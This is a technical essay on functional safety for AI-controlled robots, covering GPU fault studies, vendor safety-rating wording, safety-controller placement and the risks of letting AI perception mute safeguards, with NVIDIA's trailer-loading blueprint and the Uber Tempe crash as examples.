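Combining sensors with different measuring principles helps when the integrator chooses them to suit the conditions in the room. A scanner complements a camera in darkness, but dust impairs both because both use light. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely unaffected by poor lighting and resistant to bad weather. A pressure-sensitive mat works in darkness, glare and dust because it responds to weight, but it detects only people who step on it. Two safeVisionary2 cameras may satisfy PL d for hardware faults,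 but low sun can dazzle both. Mounting two sensors on opposite sides of the work area also makes it less likely that one stack of pallets hides a person from both.

Self-tests can detect some conditions that sensors with different operating principles do not cover. SICK's scanner can store the distance to a fixed contour, such as a floor or door frame, and switch off all its safety outputs if the measurement leaves a tolerance band. Omron offers a similar function. This would detect that the forklift had turned the post, if the band is narrow enough. A camera could check for a marker in a known place, and a lamp that blinks in a pattern set by the safety controller would also reveal a frozen image. These tests confirm only that the sensor can detect the marker or contour, so a dark trouser leg elsewhere in the field may still reflect too little light to be detected.

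The safety controller should treat missing data as a sign that the zone is occupied. Many programs treat it as a sign that the zone is clear, because they rely on a list of detected people, which is empty both when the room is empty and when the camera is covered. A safer program starts by marking every part of the zone occupied and clears a part only while fresh measurements show a surface behind it. If a dark coat absorbs the laser pulse, that part of the zone stays marked occupied and the robot stops.

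This rule needs a wall or floor within range, since a scanner facing an open hall receives no echo even when nobody is there. It also causes false stops when frames are lost. At 30 frames a second, losing one frame in a thousand would stop the robot about every 33 seconds. If the controller waited for two lost frames in a row, random losses would stop the robot only about once every nine hours, but the controller would react slightly more slowly. Dust and glare last much longer than two frames, so the controller would still stop the arm when they blocked the measurements.

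## GPU faults and the safety claims made for GPU platforms

A GPU computer running a learned policy can crash, which ends the program, or hang, which leaves the program running without output. It can also deliver a correct result too late, or a wrong result on time with no error message. Engineers call an unreported wrong result silent data corruption.

A separate safety controller stops the arm at the edge of the safety envelope whether the network was badly trained or a GPU transistor failed. GPU faults need separate attention when a safety function depends on the GPU or runs on the same chip. Several chip makers now sell processors for such designs, with safety ratings that are easy to misread.

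### What injected faults do to a GPU

Researchers inject hardware faults because natural ones are too rare to wait for. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. They held one wire at a time permanently at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect or wear might, and ran 63 small programs that add, multiply or combine matrices. The simulations took over three million simulator hours. Among the runs where the fault had an effect, about 28,000 ended in a hang or a detected error and about 25,000, almost half, ended in silent corruption, where the hardware gave no warning.

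About half of the corrupted values were zeros, often because a fault in the control logic had prevented a calculation. Another 48 per cent were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1 per cent were infinities or the special value NaN ("not a number"), which software commonly screens for. Tung and colleagues conclude that such screening may catch only a small share of corruptions. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, because they counted values rather than runs. The average corrupted run contained about 24,000 wrong values, and screening can flag a run if just one of them is an infinity or NaN.

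Many fault-testing tools flip a single bit at a time, but single-bit flips made up less than 40 per cent of the bit-flip corruptions in this simulation, compared with 72 to 98 per cent in earlier reports on ordinary processors. Error-correcting memory does not help with these faults, because the logic computes a wrong number before the memory stores it.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, studied brief disturbances instead of permanent defects. They ran six language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on a real A100 data-centre GPU and flipped bits in its registers during the calculation. The share of runs that crashed or produced different text was 21.7 per cent with one flipped bit and 85.6 per cent with eight. The second figure adds little to the first, because eight independent faults would produce almost exactly that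 rate: $1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 0.86$. Eight faults in one run would also be extremely rare outside a high-radiation setting such as a satellite, one of the uses the researchers have in mind.

The effect of a flipped bit depended heavily on its position. Computers store a decimal number as a string of digits and an exponent that sets its size. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently corrupted the output in about 24 per cent of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, against less than 1 per cent for the lowest bits. In one case, a value of 0.2 became $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. Tung and colleagues found that permanent defects changed the exponent bits least often, which is reassuring, but brief disturbances may not affect the same bits as permanent defects.

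A fault's outcome also depends on the make of GPU. In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) injected the same single-bit faults into eight programs on NVIDIA, Intel and AMD data-centre GPUs, about 141,000 faults on each. Only 10.4 per cent of the faults had the same outcome on all three. In a program that rotates a matrix, faults in memory addresses caused an outright failure in 79 per cent of runs on the NVIDIA GPU, whereas on the AMD GPU about 95 per cent of these faults let the program finish with wrong output. Across all injections, hangs occurred mainly on the Intel GPU, at a rate of 7.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent on NVIDIA and 0.2 per cent on AMD.

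These differences probably don't come from the hardware alone. Dunlavy and colleagues inserted each fault before the vendor's compiler translated the program for its own GPU, so the results also reflect the compiler and the software that manages the GPU. Whatever the cause, fault tests on one vendor's GPU give an integrator poor evidence about another's, and a new compiler version may be reason enough to repeat them.

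### From a wrong number to a moving arm

None of the three studies ran a learned policy or moved a robot. They measured what happens after a fault, not how many faults occur per hour, so their results are not enough to derive a PFH. They also counted any wrong output as a failure, even if it would have been harmless as a motion command.

The effect of a corrupted policy output on an arm depends on how the robot uses that output. Suppose a fault changes one output to zero, the most common corrupted value in the gate-level study. If the output is a joint velocity, the joint stops. If it is an absolute joint angle and the joint is at 90 degrees, the setpoint jumps 90 degrees in one 20-millisecond step. Following it would require 4,500 degrees per second, which the speed limit would prevent. If the output sets the gripper opening, zero may mean "open", and the arm would then drop its load without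 exceeding any limit.

Very large errors may have a limited effect, because many robot programs clip each action to a permitted range. A value of $10^{37}$ then becomes the largest allowed movement. Small errors are more likely to reach the arm than the language tests suggest. A language model picks the next word from a fixed list, so a slight numerical error usually leaves the choice unchanged. A policy such as π0 outputs continuous numbers, so the same error would slightly change the movement, though this is usually harmless because the policy's own random variation is probably larger.

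The effect of a fault also depends on how long it lasts. A brief disturbance spoils one action chunk. In the earlier example, the robot executes 25 of the chunk's 50 actions, or half a second of motion, before the next chunk replaces it. A permanent defect can disturb every inference that uses the damaged circuit, and may push the arm in the same direction each time. Technicians could easily mistake these errors for a slightly worse policy and retrain the network instead of replacing the GPU.

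After a crash or hang, no new setpoints arrive. Depending on the robot's software, the arm may finish the chunk of setpoints it already has and then hold its position. Watchdogs, which are timers outside the policy program, detect when commands stop or arrive late.

### Delays when programs share a GPU

A healthy GPU can also deliver late results when it runs several programs, such as a robot's policy, an object tracker and a network that detects people. Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024) measured this effect in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU*, using a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and drones. They work at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, and aerospace certification requires an upper bound on how long a program can take.

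The main test program was a neural network that helps a drone detect and avoid other drones. Alone, it completed 113 inferences per second. When a second copy ran beside it, the rate fell to 49, so an average inference took about 20 milliseconds instead of 9. Half of the GPU should allow about 56 inferences per second. The rest of the loss comes from switching, because this GPU alternates between separate applications instead of running them at the same time. At each switch, it may have to save one program's registers and reload data that the other has pushed out of the cache.

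Average slowdowns do not show how long the worst delays are. A kernel is one function that a program runs on the GPU, and a single inference uses many of them. In a simple matrix program, sharing the GPU made kernels take up to 5.5 times as long as their fastest run. In the drone network, fewer than 0.5 per cent of kernels took more than 10 times as long, but the worst took 1,200 times as long. At that rate, a kernel that normally takes 20 microseconds would take 24 milliseconds, which is longer than the 20 milliseconds between commands to a robot that needs 50 a second.

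Lesage and colleagues wrote software that makes each program wait for a lock before using the GPU. Two versions reduced the worst slowdown from 1,200 times to about 200 times, but the inference rate when programs shared the GPU dropped further, from 49 per second to 25 or 26. The network was also slower with the lock when it ran alone.

The Xavier is an old platform, and its GPU cannot reserve hardware for one program as some newer NVIDIA GPUs can, so the exact figures do not apply to current computers. Proving an upper bound on the delay is likely to remain difficult, because NVIDIA does not publish enough about the GPU's internal scheduling to calculate one. The researchers had to rely on measurements, which cannot rule out a delay longer than any they recorded.

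A late result is mainly a performance problem when the GPU runs only a policy. But if the same GPU also runs a person-detection network that can stop the arm, a late result delays the stop. A developer could then weaken the safety function by installing a larger policy, without changing the detection software.

### The parts of a safety rating

NVIDIA's IGX Thor is an industrial computer for robots with a GPU, 14 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. Its main chip also contains a safety island, a separate set of processors with its own memory, clocks and power rail. The main module plugs into a carrier board that holds an additional safety microcontroller, a small self-contained computer. The operating software, Halos Core, connects these parts and passes error signals to the island and the microcontroller.

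The platform's ratings in NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief match those in the February edition. "SIL 3" appears several times in these ratings, with different meanings.

NVIDIA describes the development process for the chip and Halos Core as compliant with ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, up to ASIL D, the standard's highest level. It calls the same process "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. This part of the rating concerns systematic faults, not how often a finished chip breaks, and it does not cover the software or network that a customer adds.

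For random faults, where hardware breaks in service, NVIDIA gives ASIL B and compatibility up to SIL 2 for the chip, and SIL 3 for the safety island only. A company that runs its safety software on the main processor cores or the GPU therefore cannot use the island's rating.

A component's ratings for systematic integrity and random-fault integrity can differ widely. Texas Instruments (2022) lists its TPS3704, a chip that monitors supply voltages, as SIL 3 for systematic integrity but only SIL 1 for random-fault integrity. A catalogue could truthfully label the chip "SIL 3" without mentioning the lower rating.

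**Diagnostic coverage.** This is the share of dangerous failures that the built-in checks detect:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of those they miss. In its launch post for the robotics version of Halos, NVIDIA supports its claim of high coverage by citing over 22,000 safety mechanisms. That count doesn't establish what percentage of dangerous failures is detected, because many mechanisms could check the same circuit and leave others unchecked. Coverage percentages belong in a failure analysis known as an FMEDA, which lists each way a part can fail and which check would detect it.

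For a complex chip without a redundant channel, SIL 2 under IEC 61508 requires at least 90 per cent of relevant failures to be safe or detected, and SIL 3 requires 99 per cent. In the gate-level simulation, the ordinary data-centre GPU detected or hung on only about 53 per cent of the faults that had an effect. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the simulation did not weight faults by likelihood or include periodic self-tests, but the gap suggests how much the added checks have to achieve.

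IGX Thor can test its own logic and memory for hidden faults. If the test runs only at start-up, a car repeats it on every trip, while a robot working three shifts may run for weeks without being tested. A car's electronics may also run for only about 10,000 hours in their lifetime, which a robot running day and night reaches in 14 months. An integrator who relies on the automotive evidence has to check whether it assumed such short use.

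NVIDIA lists hardware support for freedom from interference, including firewalls between parts of the chip, units that restrict which memory each program can reach, and a timer that detects a stuck GPU program. These features protect a safety function only if someone configures them correctly. Dunlavy and colleagues report an example of the kind of failure such features guard against. During the tests on Aurora, an American supercomputer, injected faults took whole computers offline. The operators traced the problem to a previously unknown defect in Intel's GPU software and fixed it.

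A safety rating applies to a specific version of a part, used as its safety manual prescribes. NVIDIA offers Halos Core in two configurations, one with Linux alone and one that adds the real-time operating system QNX in a separate partition. Both were in early access at launch. NVIDIA says its robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications.

SIL 2 also covers a range of failure rates, so a robot builder needs the actual rate. Suppose a GPU program detects people and the safety island decides whether to stop the arm. If the main chip contributes $5 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour and the island $2 \times 10^{-8}$, both are within their ratings, but the sum is $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$. This exceeds the $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ that ISO 10218-1:2025 allows for a safety function without a prescribed architecture. Even if the island never failed, the total would still be over the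 limit at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The failure rates for the chip and island are invented, as NVIDIA's brief contains no real ones.

### Capable, compatible, inspected and certified

NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable", which in the industry normally means that a designer can use the part in a SIL 3 safety function after meeting all the conditions in its safety manual. The part alone does not make the function SIL 3, because a capable processor connected to a single unchecked relay still gives a poor safety function.

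"Compatible" is weaker because IEC 61508, the industrial standard, does not define it as a grade of approval. NVIDIA developed the chip to the automotive standard and uses "compatible" to describe how the result corresponds to IEC 61508. That correspondence is plausible because the two standards have much in common, but a robot builder still has to show an assessor that it holds for the intended use.

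An inspected product has an inspection report, whose scope can vary widely. NVIDIA lists a report on IGX Thor by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. NVIDIA also runs its own inspection laboratory, accredited by the American body ANAB. The laboratory checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos parts correctly and then issues an "Inspection Certificate", which the customer takes to an outside agency such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions for final certification. This can save a robot maker a good deal of work. Accreditation gives some assurance of the laboratory's competence and impartiality, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in customers' success with its platform, so the outside agency's decision should carry more weight.

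When an independent body certifies a product, it issues a certificate that names the item, the standard and the level. For example, TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 088989 0053 Rev. 00* (2025), issued to Texas Instruments, lists systematic capability up to SC 3, the grade that corresponds to SIL 3. It lists hardware integrity as SIL 3 for the microcontroller domain and SIL 2 for the main domain. The certificate expires in June 2030.

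Even a genuine certificate may cover something other than the product. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Q4B 088989 0009 Rev. 02* approves the same company's "Functional Safety Hardware Process". It confirms that the company's process for developing hardware is suitable, but provides no evidence about any chip's failure rate.

NVIDIA's public wording is inconsistent. On its *Robotics Safety* web page, NVIDIA describes its hardware as "certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another, and calls Halos OS, the wider software package that includes Halos Core, "safety-certified". The page refers readers to third-party documents for the configuration and scope. In the launch post, the certification NVIDIA mentions for Halos Core is to automotive standards. For an industrial robot, the integrator should ask for the IEC 61508 certificate and check its version and configuration.

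NVIDIA provides its application note on using IGX Thor in safety-related systems only under a non-disclosure agreement, and detailed architecture documents only to registered developers. It lists a safety manual, an FMEDA and the TÜV Rheinland report among the platform's safety documents, but the public brief includes none of their findings. Chip makers commonly keep such material private because it exposes the design. An assessor can still examine it, but outsiders, including the workers beside the robot, have to rely on that assessor.

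### How other chip makers word their claims

Texas Instruments uses a similar division in its Jacinto 7 chips, which have a microcontroller island beside the main processors. In its description of the safety concept, the company calls the chips a "Safety Element out of Context", which means that it developed them without knowing the final product and had to assume how customers would use them. A robot builder has to check each assumption. For example, if the chip maker assumed that an outside device would cut power within 10 milliseconds of an error signal, and the robot's relay takes 50 milliseconds, the rating does not apply.

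The product table in Texas Instruments' *Introduction to Safety* lists some microcontrollers as rated SIL 3 and a newer one as "SIL-3 Targeted", with its outside assessment "In Progress". This wording clearly shows buyers which parts already have the rating.

In an October 2024 brief for its IQ9 robot and industrial processors, Qualcomm described the safety island on one version of the chip as "Up to SIL3-compliant". By August 2025, it had changed this to "Planned support for safety certification up to SIL3-capable". This is a much weaker claim, and a company that chose the chip based on the first brief would want to know why it changed. For the newer IQ10, which it offers for humanoid robots and collaborative arms, Qualcomm again advertises an "Up to SIL-3 dedicated safety island".

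AMD's safety claims for its Versal AI Edge Gen 2 chips differ by market. In its industrial brief, AMD lists SIL 3 certification as "targeted" for processors in lockstep and SIL 2 as "targeted" for the GPU and the AI accelerator. In its automotive brief, AMD describes the lockstep processors as certified to ASIL D. Both claims may be true, because automotive certification does not automatically cover a factory robot.

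| Platform | Part with the higher rating | GPU or main processors | Status in the vendor's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA IGX Thor | Safety island, SIL 3 | SIL 2 | "Compatible"; island "capable" |
| Texas Instruments Jacinto 7 | Up to SIL 3, depending on the part of the chip | Not stated separately in the safety concept | Assessed by TÜV SÜD, certificate to follow (2022) |
| Qualcomm IQ9 | Safety island, SIL 3 | No rating given | "Planned" |
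| AMD Versal AI Edge Gen 2 | Lockstep processors, SIL 3 | SIL 2 for the GPU | "Targeted" in the industrial brief |

NVIDIA and AMD both give the GPU a lower safety rating than the small processors that can supervise it. This is sensible because a GPU contains far more circuitry than a microcontroller, and duplicating all of it would take too much space and power.

### Where the safety controller sits

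Chip makers have a reasonable case for putting safety functions near the GPU. A mobile or humanoid robot has little room for extra hardware, and a person-detection network needs a powerful processor. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building IGX Thor and Halos OS into its system for detecting people. But an industrial arm usually comes with its own certified safety controller, so the integrator has less to gain from moving speed and force limits onto the GPU platform.

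The integrator can choose among four placements:

| Placement | What is separate | What it still shares with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate unit | Chip, board, internal power supply, memory and clock | Mains supply, cabinet air and perhaps a network |
| Microcontroller on the carrier board | Chip, memory and clock | Board, incoming power, heat, and possibly the connection for software updates |
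| Safety island on the chip | Processors, memory, power rail and clock | Silicon, package, heat, board and incoming power |
| Hypervisor partition | Operating system, assigned memory and processor time | Processor cores, main memory, clocks, power and the hypervisor itself |

Running the safety functions on a separate unit, typically the arm's own safety controller, leaves the fewest ways for one event to affect both computers. It also lets technicians replace the GPU computer without touching the safety functions. However, the separate unit receives little information about the GPU's condition. It can detect that the arm is moving too fast, but not that the GPU is overheating, unless someone adds a sensor.

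A microcontroller on the carrier board can receive error signals directly and react before the arm moves badly. A designer might use a chip such as Texas Instruments' AM261, which is approved up to SIL 3 for both hardware integrity and systematic capability, according to Zou (2025), an engineer at TÜV SÜD. The rating does not cover the board around the chip. A coolant leak or a surge on the incoming 24-volt line can damage the microcontroller and the GPU together. The designer has to ensure that the arm stops when both fail, for example by using an output that must keep switching on and off to hold the brakes open.

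*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety island that runs safety programs in a protected area. The island also supervises the powerful processor beside it by checking for errors, starting tests and restricting how programs share memory and data links.

They also compare tight and loose coupling. A tightly coupled island is wired into the main chip's internal connections, so it can detect faults in detail and react almost at once, but engineers have to redesign it for each chip. A loosely coupled island is on its own piece of silicon in the same package. It fails more independently and works with different chips, but it detects faults in less detail and reacts more slowly. NVIDIA describes its island as "physically isolated" from the main processors, but it is on the same chip, so a crack in the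 silicon or extreme heat could still affect both. In the brief, the company writes more carefully that separate power and clocks make the island "maximally independent".

A hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, shares the most hardware between the AI and safety programs. In NVIDIA's version, Linux runs the AI programs in one partition and QNX runs the safety programs in another. QNX can continue if the Linux side crashes. Both still use the same processor cores and main memory, so the relevant hardware rating is the main chip's SIL 2, not the island's SIL 3. Heavy GPU memory traffic from camera images may also delay the safety program. Lesage and colleagues did not test delays between the GPU and ordinary processor cores, so their results do not show how large this delay might be. The designer would have to measure it under the heaviest load and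 have the island stop the robot if the safety program misses its deadline.

Some vendors argue that their products make a separate safety controller unnecessary. AMD makes this argument for cars, and an article hosted by Intel makes it for NexCOBOT's SCB100, a robot control board with a safety island, citing cost and complexity. The article calls the board "SIL2/SC3 ready", another term that does not mean certified. The argument may hold for a new robot that its maker designs and certifies around such a board. On an arm that already has a certified controller, removing that controller would eliminate one box, but also the physical separation that makes the safety case easy to check.

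Abella and colleagues consider an outside microcontroller sufficient if it can handle every error in the powerful processor and bring the system to a safe state in time. A fixed arm that can stop safely meets this condition for most motions, whatever the fault in the GPU. A system that must keep computing to stay safe does not meet it and needs more fault tolerance in the main processor. A person-detection network is a borderline case, since the arm can stop when the network fails, but only if something detects the failure.

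The placements can also be combined. The safety island could detect GPU faults and request an early stop, while the arm's own safety controller enforces the speed and force limits. If the island can add stops but cannot loosen limits, the arm controller's protection remains in place when the island fails. NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint also proposes letting AI perception change the robot's protective behaviour, and that use needs a different safety argument.

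### A correct calculation can still give an unsafe command

All the ratings above concern whether hardware and software carry out their instructions correctly. Let $f_w(o)$ be the action that a network with weights $w$ should produce from observation $o$, and let $a$ be the action that the GPU actually delivers. Let $S(x)$ be the set of actions that are safe in the real situation $x$. Hardware integrity makes it likely that

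$$a = f_w(o)$$

Safety requires

$$a \in S(x)$$

Fault-free GPU computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to act safely. If someone reaches across the tray while the arm is placing a bracket, and the network has never learned to wait for a hand, the GPU can compute the network's output correctly and still send a velocity command that drives the bracket into the person's wrist. If a fault had changed that command to zero, the arm would have stopped and nobody would have been hurt.

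Running the same policy on redundant hardware does not catch the policy's own errors. NVIDIA lists pairs of processors, such as the GPU and the main processor cores, that a designer can use to check each other. But if both run the same network on the same image, they produce the same unsafe action, and comparing their outputs does not reveal it. A SIL 3 development process for the chip is not evidence that the policy is safe either, because it does not cover the customer's weights.

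A learned policy can command unsafe motions far more often than its GPU fails dangerously. Suppose a policy performs 60 tasks an hour and commands one unsafe motion in every 1,000 tasks. That makes 0.06 unsafe commands an hour. A GPU that only just met SIL 2 would add at most one dangerous hardware failure in a million hours, which is 60,000 times rarer. Even with a GPU that never failed, the arm would still receive an unsafe command about every 17 hours.

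## Letting AI perception relax or mute a safety function

Some developers want a neural network to influence the safety controller as well as the arm. The network detects people in camera images, and its output changes how strict the safety functions are. The harm a wrong output can do depends on whether it can only tighten the safety envelope or can also loosen it.

### One-way and two-way authority

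An AI system has one-way authority if its output can only restrict the machine, by requesting a slowdown or stop or preventing a start. It has two-way authority if its output can also relax restrictions, by raising a speed limit, selecting a less restrictive zone or muting a sensor. Muting means deliberately suspending a safety function while the machine keeps running.

Take an arm with a safety-rated laser scanner and a ceiling camera that supplies a person-detection network. Let $B$ be true when the scanner detects someone and $A$ be true when the network does. If the network can only add stops, either detection is enough. If the network can mute the scanner whenever it detects nobody, the arm stops only when both detect the person:

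$$\text{one-way: stop} = B \lor A \qquad\qquad \text{two-way: stop} = B \land A$$

Suppose the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the network misses one in 100, independently of each other. With one-way authority, where the network can only add stops, the arm fails to stop for one person in a million. With two-way authority, where the network can also cancel the scanner's stops, the arm fails to stop for about one person in 99, roughly 100 times as often as with the scanner alone. Dust or glare that affects both sensors would raise the one-way failure rate, but never above that of the scanner alone.

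| Network's error | One-way authority | Two-way authority |
|---|---|---|
| It reports a person who is not there | The arm slows or stops needlessly | The scanner stays active, and the arm may stop needlessly |
| It misses a person who is there | The scanner can still stop the arm | The arm keeps moving even if the scanner detects the person |

Even if AI perception can only tighten safety limits while the robot runs, it can lead an integrator to loosen them during design. If the integrator shrinks the scanner's protective field because the camera normally slows the arm earlier, people's safety depends on the camera. The integrator can check for this by asking whether the risk assessment still holds with the network switched off.

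NVIDIA listed responses for the IGX Orin, an earlier industrial computer, such as warning workers, slowing or stopping a machine, and preventing it from starting. These only add caution. NVIDIA's newer material describes an AI agent that slows or stops the robot when something enters a protected area, but also allows higher speeds when the area is clear.

### The trailer-loading example

NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, part of the robotics safety package it launched in June 2026, is reference software that developers can adapt. It supplements a robot's own sensors with cameras mounted around the building. In the main example, an automated forklift loads a trailer at a warehouse dock. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safeguards when the forklift is in the trailer and there are no people in the trailer or in a restricted zone around the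 door. The system restores the safeguards when the forklift leaves, a person is detected in either area, or the software reports a fault.

A neural network detects and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. Other software turns the tracks into events, such as a person entering the restricted zone or a forklift crossing a line at the trailer door.

Meanwhile, a Safety AI Monitor checks the same video for unfamiliar input. During installation it records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. In use, it reports a camera as untrustworthy if the image differs from that record for long enough, or if the video is lost or corrupted. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, every camera also counts as untrusted at start-up until it has delivered a run of healthy frames.

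A Safety Event Integrator then combines events from different cameras, checks their timestamps, and passes the result to the Safety Decision Maker, a small program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The decision maker sends the command to mute or restore the safeguards. It can run on the safety island of NVIDIA's IGX Thor, but NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the event software stays on the main processor cores even then.

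### Following a missed worker through the system

Suppose a worker is crouching in the trailer to pick up a strap, and the network fails to detect them in a clear image.

| Stage | What it receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Camera perception | A clear image of the worker | The network detects nobody, so no event reports a person |
| Safety AI Monitor | The same image, with normal brightness and sharpness | It reports a healthy camera |
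| Event integrator | No event about a person | It has nothing to combine or reject |
| Decision maker | A report that the forklift has entered, and none of a person | It follows its rule and mutes the safeguards |
| Forklift's onboard sensors | A reflection from the worker, if they are in range | The detection no longer triggers a stop |

Every stage after the first works as designed. The monitor for unfamiliar input doesn't help because it checks image properties such as brightness and contrast, which a person in an unusual posture hardly changes. NVIDIA writes that the decision maker "always knows whether people are present in the loading area", but it receives only what the earlier stages report, and it has just muted the sensors most likely to catch the error.

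A second camera with a better view could catch the error, depending on how the integrator combines the cameras' reports. NVIDIA's launch post describes a high confidence threshold that events must meet before they reach the decision maker. A threshold that suppresses false alarms could also suppress a correct report from the only camera with a clear view of the worker. Safeguards should be muted only when every camera needed to cover the area reports it clear, and a detection by any one camera should be enough to restore them.

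The staleness check needs similar care. According to the launch post, the system discards events that arrive too late, although NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* describes forwarding some of them with a "stale" label. Discarding an old report that the area is clear makes sense, but an old report that someone has entered remains a reason to restore the safeguards, because the person may well still be there.

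Even a correct detection can be lost in transit. The *Deployment Guide* says that the software silently drops malformed messages and that some connection problems appear only as an absence of events. It also lists persistent connection loss as a cause of a software-failure signal, but elsewhere says that receive errors do not generate one. An integrator would have to test whether a lost connection restores the safeguards.

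Another monitor, which checks the perception software, is still a preview feature. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* warn that when this monitor reports a fault, the decision maker logs new events without acting on them. If the forklift's safeguards were already muted when someone walked in, the system could ignore the event that should restore them, unless another fault check intervened. NVIDIA says that it has not validated this behaviour for safety use and that developers can leave the monitor out.

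The system does fail safely in other cases. If the decision maker detects a fault, such as lost heartbeats from the event software, or if all the safety-relevant cameras are untrustworthy, it orders the safeguards back on and keeps them on until it receives a release request. The guide does not list the loss of a single camera as a cause of this lockout, although the launch post gives steam over one camera as an example of a condition that triggers a response. If a camera has the only view of one corner of the trailer, its loss should also restore the safeguards.

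The command to restore the safeguards must also reach the forklift. According to the NVIDIA guide, the decision maker logs a failed transmission but does not automatically retry it. By default, the demonstration program that receives the commands reports a lost connection only after ten missed heartbeats, or about 55 seconds. On a production forklift, the permission to mute would need to expire within a fraction of a second unless the decision maker renewed it. That would solve the communication problem, but the decision maker would still keep renewing the permission if the neural network had failed to detect the worker.

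In conventional muting, such as when a conveyor carries a pallet through a light curtain, two or four sensors detect the pallet and briefly suspend the curtain. ABB describes a muting function that locks the machine or prevents a restart if the signals arrive in the wrong order or muting exceeds a time limit. These sensors have to detect something that looks like a pallet before they remove protection, whereas in the trailer example, a failure to detect a person helps to remove it.

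### The case for muting

NVIDIA argues that existing safeguards do not work well inside a trailer. Space is tight, and the onboard sensors wrongly detect cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. Muting those sensors makes the task practical, and the external cameras limit the muting to times when the area appears empty. If someone enters or a camera image degrades, the safeguards turn back on.

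FORT Robotics (2026), a company building on the blueprint, also argues that onboard sensors and conservative limits cause costly slowdowns. Both companies sell such systems, and neither gives a measured rate of failing to detect people in its launch statement. But the problem they describe is plausible, and frequent false stops can lead staff to bypass a safeguard. If a warehouse would otherwise mute the sensors whenever a forklift entered a trailer, making the muting depend on the cameras would be an improvement.

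NVIDIA also claims that the system covers people more reliably than onboard sensors alone. External cameras can detect someone hidden from the forklift by its load, and they could then stop the forklift without ever muting its sensors. Muting improves productivity, but it isn't needed for this safety benefit.

A more conventional design is possible because a trailer usually has one open end. A person could check that the trailer is empty and press a reset button, and safety-rated sensors would then guard the entrance. The AI cameras could still block the muting if they detected someone. The entrance sensors would have to distinguish the forklift from a person, which adds cost, but a missed detection by the network could no longer remove protection on its own.

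### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

In its launch post, NVIDIA calls the trailer-loading example "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland". A safety concept normally describes the hazards, the safety functions that address them and the design meant to carry them out. NVIDIA's wording does not mean that TÜV Rheinland certified the finished system, the person-detection network or an installation in a warehouse. The post does not state which standard the inspectors used, what level they considered or what they found.

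According to NVIDIA (2026), TÜV Rheinland was separately inspecting IGX Thor, the Halos OS software and the sensor connection for "functional safety certification readiness" when the company announced the product on 22 June 2026. The blueprint is in early access, and the *Release Notes* for version 1.3 advise against using some of its features in production.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

Engineers have previously disabled an independent safeguard because it interfered with an experimental system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concerns a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing the road.

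Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber's software also could not brake in an emergency. Uber told investigators that this reduced the potential for erratic vehicle behaviour, according to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*. The company relied on the human operator to intervene.

Uber's software detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle. It classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and its prediction of her path changed each time. KQED reports that 1.3 seconds before the impact, the software determined that emergency braking was necessary. The operator intervened less than a second before the collision and began to brake only after it.

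In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB concluded that disabling Volvo's functions without fully replacing their capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads. That conclusion holds whether or not Volvo's brakes would have prevented this collision, because Uber had replaced a safeguard that did not rely on its experimental software with one that depended on an operator reacting in time.

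The trailer example has the same weakness, since a stop that looks unnecessary to one system may be the other system's correct response to a person. But the Tempe case is not a precedent for AI deciding when to mute a safeguard, because Uber's engineers disabled Volvo's functions for all computer-controlled driving. NVIDIA's system mutes the forklift's safeguards only under certain conditions and restores them after many kinds of fault. Volvo's functions assisted a driver, while an industrial robot's protective stop must meet a required Performance Level. Uber also had a reason to avoid false stops, since a car that brakes sharply on a public road may cause another collision. That reason hardly applies to a slow forklift in a trailer or an arm bolted to the floor.

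### Why the AI becomes part of the safety function

An AI report that can mute a protective stop is a safety input, like a policy's selection of its own speed zone. The safety island covers only the decision maker, but the safety function then also includes the cameras, the person-detection network, the event software and the connection to the robot. Every part needs the integrity that the protective stop requires.

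An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a forklift makes ten trips into trailers an hour, someone is in the danger area on one trip in 1,000, and the AI misses that person once in 100 times. The rate at which the forklift drives with its safeguards muted near a person is

$$10 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-4}\ \text{per hour}$$

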